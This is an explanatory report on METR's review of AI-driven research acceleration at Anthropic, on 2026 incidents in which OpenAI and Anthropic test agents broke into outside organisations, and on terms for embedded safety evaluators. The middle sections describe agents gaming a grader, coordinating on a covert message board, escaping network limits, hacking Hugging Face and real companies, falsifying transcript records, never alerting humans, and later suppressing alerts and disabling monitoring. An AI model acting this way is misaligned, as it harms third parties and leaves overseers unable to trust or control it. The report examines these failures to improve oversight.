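### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It judged that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

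If Anthropic is working at twice its earlier pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the company would still be working at 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, the multiplier is about 1.2 if the overall pace is 1.3 times the earlier one, and about 2.1 if it is 3 times.

In its Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic had tested whether AI was doubling the pace of development. METR's central figures fall slightly short of a doubling, but the upper end of its range reaches it. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in a comment that Zvi quotes that, from her reading of the findings and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

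METR gave less weight to evidence that pointed to much larger gains. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these answers were accurate and the overall pace of progress had only doubled, each doubling of staff productivity would have sped up progress by only about 21%. Research may depend so heavily on computing power and other limited resources that extra labour helps little, or people may overestimate what AI does for them, and both are probably true to some extent.

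METR's earlier survey of technical workers (METR, 2026) supports some scepticism. Respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, and METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* likewise called it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI made staff four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

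Code output has a similar problem. Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. But METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued from the same figure that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code was as good and concise as the old.

In a simple version of this kind of model, research output is proportional to *C*^*a* × *W*^(1−*a*), where *C* is code, *W* is all other work and *a* is the importance of code. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^*a*, so it doubles when *a* is one-third. But if half of the new code is padding, output rises by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, researchers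 who produce twice as much don't necessarily improve models twice as fast.

The estimates therefore measure different things, and the most dramatic ones are furthest from the pace of model development:

| Estimate | What it describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 12x | Staff members' own view of their productivity | Informal self-reports |
| 8x | Code merged per engineer per day | Counts quantity, not quality |
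| More than 2x | Researcher output, as modelled by Kwa | Assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old |
| Just under 2x | Anthropic's private estimate in August | Not in the public report |
| 1.9x (1.5–2.8) | Rise in Anthropic's benchmark index, from METR | Depends on the earlier trend |
| 1.4x | METR's estimate with all developers included | Other labs may tune more closely to benchmarks |
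| About 2x (1.3–3) | METR's overall judgment on well-specified tasks | Relies partly on redacted evidence |

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some of the redacted material was difficult even to describe without revealing it.

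Readers can examine and criticise METR's benchmark estimate. They have much less evidence for judging METR's statement that it saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, because, according to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was also less sure of this conclusion. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Of everything in the assessment, this part has the greatest bearing on whether development will accelerate further.

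Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons and would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy.

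The roadmap argument is reasonable for information about particular research methods. But there are both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy here, so outsiders can't tell which led to any particular redaction. The argument also applies to publication rather than all outside access. Congress or a second evaluator could check METR's reasoning without giving rivals the details. Zvi supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the information.

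Brinsa was more critical, writing that the public had received "the verdict without the evidence". Anthropic also had little commercial reason to suppress the headline, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and investors may welcome news that its models are improving twice as fast. Letting METR publish that conclusion is therefore limited evidence that Anthropic would have allowed a more damaging one.

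Zvi was not surprised by the conclusion but noted that others, including METR's own team, had not expected such a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These lower expectations make it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for, but they don't make up for the evidence readers can't see.

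### Mistakes, weak arguments and new risks

METR's main findings fall into three groups, and it needed different material to make each kind:

| Kind of finding | What METR found | What it drew on |
|---|---|---|
| Error of reasoning | A small, coarse survey could not establish the level of risk | The February report and METR's earlier research |
| Error of reasoning | The February report overlooked acceleration before full automation | The argument in the report |
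| Error of reasoning | "Not yet by a factor of 2" concealed an estimate close to two | The private version of the August report |
| Error of fact | Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a negative one | Probably the survey responses |
| New risk | Agents inside labs could plausibly start small rogue deployments | Internal models and information from four companies |
| New risk | Development had roughly doubled in pace, with no clear bottleneck | Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff |

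METR didn't reject Anthropic's overall risk rating in any of its reviews of the February and August reports. Its criticisms of the reasoning are still useful, because an argument that reaches the right answer for a weak model can reach the wrong one for a stronger model. Anthropic's focus on full automation did little harm for Opus 4.6, but by November partial automation was METR's main explanation for the doubled pace.

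The single error of fact doesn't show that such mistakes are rare. A reviewer can find a miscounted answer only by comparing the summary with the underlying responses. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the text of the August report, so they would probably have missed a similar mistake in it.

The rogue-deployment and acceleration findings were also newer to the public than to the labs. The companies supplied much of the evidence for both, and Anthropic had already acknowledged in private that its research might have doubled in speed. METR produced a clearer and more specific finding in March. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, METR reported, discovered several novel vulnerabilities.

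## Incidents in 2026: who found them, and what outside investigators added

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests of how well they could hack. Nobody planned these failures or scheduled a check for them, so how they were discovered gives some idea of who notices when a lab loses control of a model.

### Who noticed first

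Hugging Face discovered the best-known break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

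OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The companies had been investigating the same attack, one at its source and the other at its target. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July.

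That announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It began the review on 23 July, according to Alspach's (2026) *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, and a week later disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* dates the earliest of the three cases to April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in test sessions that its first review had missed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

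Three more cases came to light in other ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an incident, reported by UK AISI on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the hijackings. California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

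| Date in 2026 | Lab and event | Who noticed first | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic: an early Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems during a test | Lab, in August | 9 September | About eight months |
| From April | Anthropic: three Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | Lab, in July | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
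| June | OpenAI: models allegedly accessed non-public data on Australian government websites | Unclear | November at the latest | Five months or so at most |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI: agents broke into Hugging Face | Victim | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Five and ten days from the start |
| By early August | Anthropic: Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK AISI test | Evaluator reported it | 4 August | Unclear |
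| By early September | OpenAI: agents hijacked a wiki and other sites | Lab knew, press revealed it | Early September | Unclear |

An outside evaluator reported only one of the six incidents, and that incident happened in the evaluator's own test. This is weak evidence about the skill of outside evaluators, because most of them cannot see a lab's live internal systems and had no chance of noticing the Hugging Face attack. The table also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. The owner of a small website may miss a serious intrusion that a company with a good security team would probably detect.

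Publicity seems to have done more than routine checks to uncover incidents. Within a week of starting its review, Anthropic found break-ins that it had missed since April.

### The warnings before the attack

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face incident to May. During training, it had accidentally given some agents tasks they couldn't complete, such as filling in a spreadsheet from files they couldn't reach. The agents looked for help in an internal store of software packages, one of the few tools they had, and began leaving notes for each other there. By 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access.

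On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders linked it to a hacking test and to the message board, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the test. A week later the agents overloaded the package store, which crashed. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had gained administrator control over the store. The company took it offline, fixed the flaw they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day agents set up another message board and got out through a different flaw.

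Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication, although responders had identified the board two weeks before the attack. The existing monitoring tool had raised the alarm, so more tools would not have fixed that problem.

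### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's report, covers seven questions that METR agreed with the company, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning showed and whether the agents tried to hide their actions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

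The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. That method would exaggerate how many of the agents attacked Hugging Face. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped, so the team had about 1,300 transcripts in total, including the raw chain of thought. It also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

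Three people could not have read all the transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or very roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, more than 30 working years, to read them all. The team therefore had AI agents read the transcripts and pick out excerpts for people to check. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

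### Why 700 agents joined in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and those with impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used Sol.

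Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the hidden strings without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this grader, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had never set up such a grader, and METR believes the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the strings they already had.

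In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR's findings partly support this explanation, but METR concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Its analysis agents classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main goal for about 60%, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they found the two goals hard to separate.

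The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined it. One agent called the activity malicious and decided to stay out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

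The agents also cooperated. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. METR judged that together they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A safety test that runs one agent at a time would miss what agents can do together.

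The agents deliberately misrecorded actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases METR found were small experiments, apparently aimed at the imagined grader rather than at people. They are still a serious problem for outside investigators, who rely on transcripts as evidence.

### What the investigators couldn't establish

Using Sol as an analyst introduced errors. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart, and its summaries tended to take the point of view of the agent they described. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. METR didn't catch Sol lying but couldn't rule it out. A model from another lab would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would probably have been reluctant to share its confidential transcripts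 with a competitor's model.

Some of the scans covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. In one of these, METR saw no agent that considered the attack an intended part of its task. The 95% upper bound on the share of such agents is still about 10% if the scan covered 30 randomly chosen transcripts, and about 26% if it covered 10.

The investigators estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They couldn't query the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident, so they couldn't test their explanations by changing the task and running it again.

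OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. The investigation did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how well the company responded or how the behaviour had developed in training. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. But METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

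### What outsiders added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI's report is more informative about the damage and the company's mistakes. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's infrastructure, and that intrusion set off the alert on 19 July.

Outside investigators added the most about how the agents reasoned and cooperated. METR found that many agents recognised they were breaking the rules and carried on, and that much of their effort went into deceiving a grader. OpenAI called the agents' actions a byproduct of their attempts to solve the test, which is true but makes them sound less troubling than METR's findings do.

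METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check it. The security company CrowdStrike and others helped OpenAI validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's side of the response. OpenAI's admissions about missed warnings are fairly credible because they are embarrassing, but that gives readers no reason to trust that the list is complete.

The main unanswered question is why the agents were so ready to do this. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the internal agents while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so training may have rewarded the behaviour that later got out of control. METR couldn't investigate this, and OpenAI redacted some of what it had told METR about the model's training. The full investigation METR has proposed for such cases would cover this and check whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause,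 but METR acknowledges it could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### When the test causes the harm

Testers usually switch off customer-facing safeguards when they measure a model's maximum hacking ability. OpenAI believes its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face attack, and METR thought the cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A capability test can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use of the same model. Even with the filters off, testers can monitor the model and restrict its connections.

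Outside evaluators face the same danger. According to Anthropic, all four of its incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by one partner. The partner in the first three was the security firm Irregular. Claude was told it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected by mistake. SC Media reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Neither company noticed until Anthropic increased its monitoring in July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

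The most serious case involved a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In two of the runs it wrongly concluded that the company was part of the test. This was the only case in which a model continued its attack after working out that the target was probably real.

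Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets, according to Alspach.

Anthropic found these three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The fourth incident showed that even the full review was incomplete. The rate is also a poor measure of how often Claude would attack a real system given the opportunity, because the total may include many runs without a working internet connection.

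When partners hand over work on a test, each side may assume that the other has checked the network. UK AISI's incident was different because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. A full simulation, like the one UK AISI used to test Astra, avoids this danger but may be less realistic.

Evaluators are also targets for human attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key to its account for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator with deeper access to unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

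### Changes after the incidents

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the package store from the affected research environment and initially cut off all outbound connections from that environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model. Its longer-term plans include monitoring agents' chain of thought, regular automated security testing and a central incident response process, which would address the failure to pass on the June warning.

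These measures didn't end the problem. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Anthropic scanned its records again and found the four known incidents but no others as severe. METR checked its own evaluations and, by 31 August, had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Both labs pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

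Anthropic asked METR to investigate its incidents, on broader terms than OpenAI had allowed. According to The Straits Times, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. That could help it establish whether the break-ins were part of a wider pattern. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. The Indian Express notes that METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation. No findings on the break-ins appear to have become public by December 2026.

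### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company violated the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws by knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and by misleading the public about safety. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab had identified.

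Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's report contains evidence for and against this. Its agents had already reached the internet in May and taken control of the package store in June, and the company restarted the tests two days after discovering the takeover. But it had fixed the flaw it knew about, and the agents escaped in July through a different one that it hadn't discovered.

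*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes Bonta's statement that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number still matters because METR's investigation didn't cover whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a broader pattern.

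The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000, though another way of counting could make it much larger. Bonta's requests for court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits are probably a greater threat to the company.

A lab that expects its incident reports to be used as evidence against it has a reason to record and share less. But OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacked wiki before California sued, so voluntary disclosure was already incomplete.

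## Evaluators working inside the lab, and their right to publish

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. The first step of his plan was to let outside evaluators work inside the labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

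The companies also made promises about publication. Reuters reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them a few days later. At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord has no rules for it, so the labs and evaluators had to negotiate the terms themselves.

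Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, as Clubic explains. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outside observer, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Lab staff likewise know things that a tester with an API connection does not, such as what their unreleased models did last week and which alerts someone dismissed.

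Anthropic admits that the comparison with bank examiners isn't perfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator, which chooses them and can order the bank to change. A lab chooses its own embedded evaluators, and they can't order it to do anything. Much of what bank examiners find stays confidential, but that matters less because the regulator can act on it. Embedded evaluators' main power is to tell the public what they find, and they lose most of it if the lab controls their report.

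### The fight over editorial control

OpenAI had tried embedding on a small scale before the pledges, when one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research attacked its internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on company devices that never left the building. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

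OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

A ban on mentioning redactions makes even a favourable report less credible. Suppose evaluators find something serious in 20 of 100 evaluations, and labs keep half of those findings out of the public reports. Readers then see 90 reports without a serious finding, 10 of which (11%) are misleading. Since readers can't tell which 10, they have to discount all 90. If evaluators can say that a lab removed something important, readers can set those 10 aside and trust the other 80 as far as they trust the evaluators.

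On 22 September, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. The document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model's safety that can be tested against evidence. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and states the assumptions and remaining risks.

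OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence supports its safety cases and whether its teams follow the conditions those cases set. It also wanted them to examine whether training rewards deception and to use grey-box access to test its safeguards. Labs would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. According to Reuters, OpenAI also said that labs and assessors should agree on scope and access beforehand, and that assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings.

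Delaying publication to allow time to fix a security hole makes sense, because publishing too early helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify for other findings. If staff ignored an alert, for example, attackers have nothing to exploit, and a delay mostly helps the company prepare its reply.

Reuters then reported that the labs' private talks did not match their public promises. Two people familiar with the discussions said that, as recently as 5 October, both labs were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. One of them said the measures being discussed to prevent leaks included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators.

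Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

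The sources are anonymous, but the labs' replies are consistent with much of what they said. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but that doesn't rule out a broad right to cut parts of them. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

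Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

### Anthropic's six and OpenAI's four

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. The six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae reports that Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The terms exclude customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

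Anthropic excludes architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic, but Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the six apart from the rest of its staff, and even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see the team's work.

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has three tiers:

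- **First tier:** The evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier:** The evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions it can challenge in public.
- **Third tier:** The evaluator has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights. Accenture's Faculty is due to work on red teaming, alignment evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

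OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. It gave each of four groups a specific assignment instead of giving one team wide access. thezvi quotes OpenAI and the evaluators at length on the terms.

A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results influence release decisions.

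METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. METR can sample checkpoints, monitoring data and records of the model's attempts, and it sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a broader test of its monitoring, but the scope isn't settled. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

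| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR in the top tier; SecureBio and Faculty with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Staff and time | Six people from METR | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Subject | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | A separate assignment for each group |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams use | Selected models, data and records; no Slack |
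| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo: approved staff; OpenAI must join in for others |
| Lab's power over the report | METR: no veto, but redactions in narrow preset categories | Apollo: requests to redact confidential information |
| What evaluators may say about cuts | METR: whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo: how they affect its conclusions |

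METR is in both programmes, so any ban on working at two labs at once can't cover whole organisations. It could still apply to individual researchers.

METR had published its preferred approach, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It divides the work into three parts: examining a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment; finding out whether internal agents could cause serious harm without getting caught; and measuring how much AI is accelerating research. METR also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

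Anthropic's terms would allow METR to work on all three parts. OpenAI's terms cover less. In a footnote that thezvi quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that its assignment for METR was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR could still find out a great deal from a single training run about how a model learns to misbehave, but not whether the problem is common across the company.

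### What happens to an unfavourable finding

The difference between the contracts would matter if, for example, an employee told an evaluator that an internal model had twice switched off its own monitoring and that the team had kept using it.

At Anthropic, the employee could tell METR directly. METR could then use its own access to look for records of the two episodes and ask other staff about them. Anthropic could require METR to redact only information in the preset categories, such as a detail about the model's architecture, and couldn't stop it from publishing its conclusions about the incident. METR could also tell readers that it considered a redaction unjustified, as long as it didn't reveal the missing information. If SecureBio made a similar discovery in its own field, it would need Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

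At OpenAI, the same tip would have to pass several more checks. Apollo is assessing four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert the company's control.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The tip would fall under the third claim, so Apollo could pursue it. But if the employee who approached Apollo wasn't on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI would then probably learn who had come forward.

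Apollo also couldn't publish what the employee said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it (the terms call this "attestation") or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it couldn't ask for cuts just because a finding was unfavourable. Apollo could explain how the cuts affected its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

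There is a reasonable case for attestation. An employee may be mistaken, or may describe a plan that the company later dropped, and a published error could unfairly damage the lab. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can get official statements about what they learn informally.

But some important facts exist mainly in people's memories and messages. In June, on-call staff at OpenAI advised that a hacking test could continue after an alert. A log might show that the test continued, but not why. An evaluator without access to the company's Slack would have to ask the people involved, then ask OpenAI to confirm an account that made the company look careless.

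Transluce's restriction is even tighter, because it can't publicly share results about internal-only models. If it discovered the two episodes in the example, readers might never hear of them. This is a serious limitation because the Hugging Face attack involved an internal model.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

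Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post carried by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

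OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust". It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged misconduct included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

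Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published details of what the researchers allegedly shared, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending themselves. But both accounts involve contact with outside safety organisations. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, its remaining employees have learned that a mistake in dealing with an evaluator could get them fired. An employee who is unsure whether something is confidential now has a strong reason to keep quiet.

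Clear written permission would help, and Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues comes close to that. OpenAI's list of approved staff also clarifies the rules, but mainly for the people on it. Someone who isn't on the list and knows about a problem that management hasn't noticed would take a bigger risk by speaking.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI chose METR as one of the four groups in November. All three researchers nevertheless regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access during the week he left. He asked colleagues why the talks were needed after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

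### Access short of the promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. "They help you find your blind spots," she said of such conversations. OpenAI's descriptions of the assignments for Apollo and Transluce mention researchers who can provide context, which supports her count.

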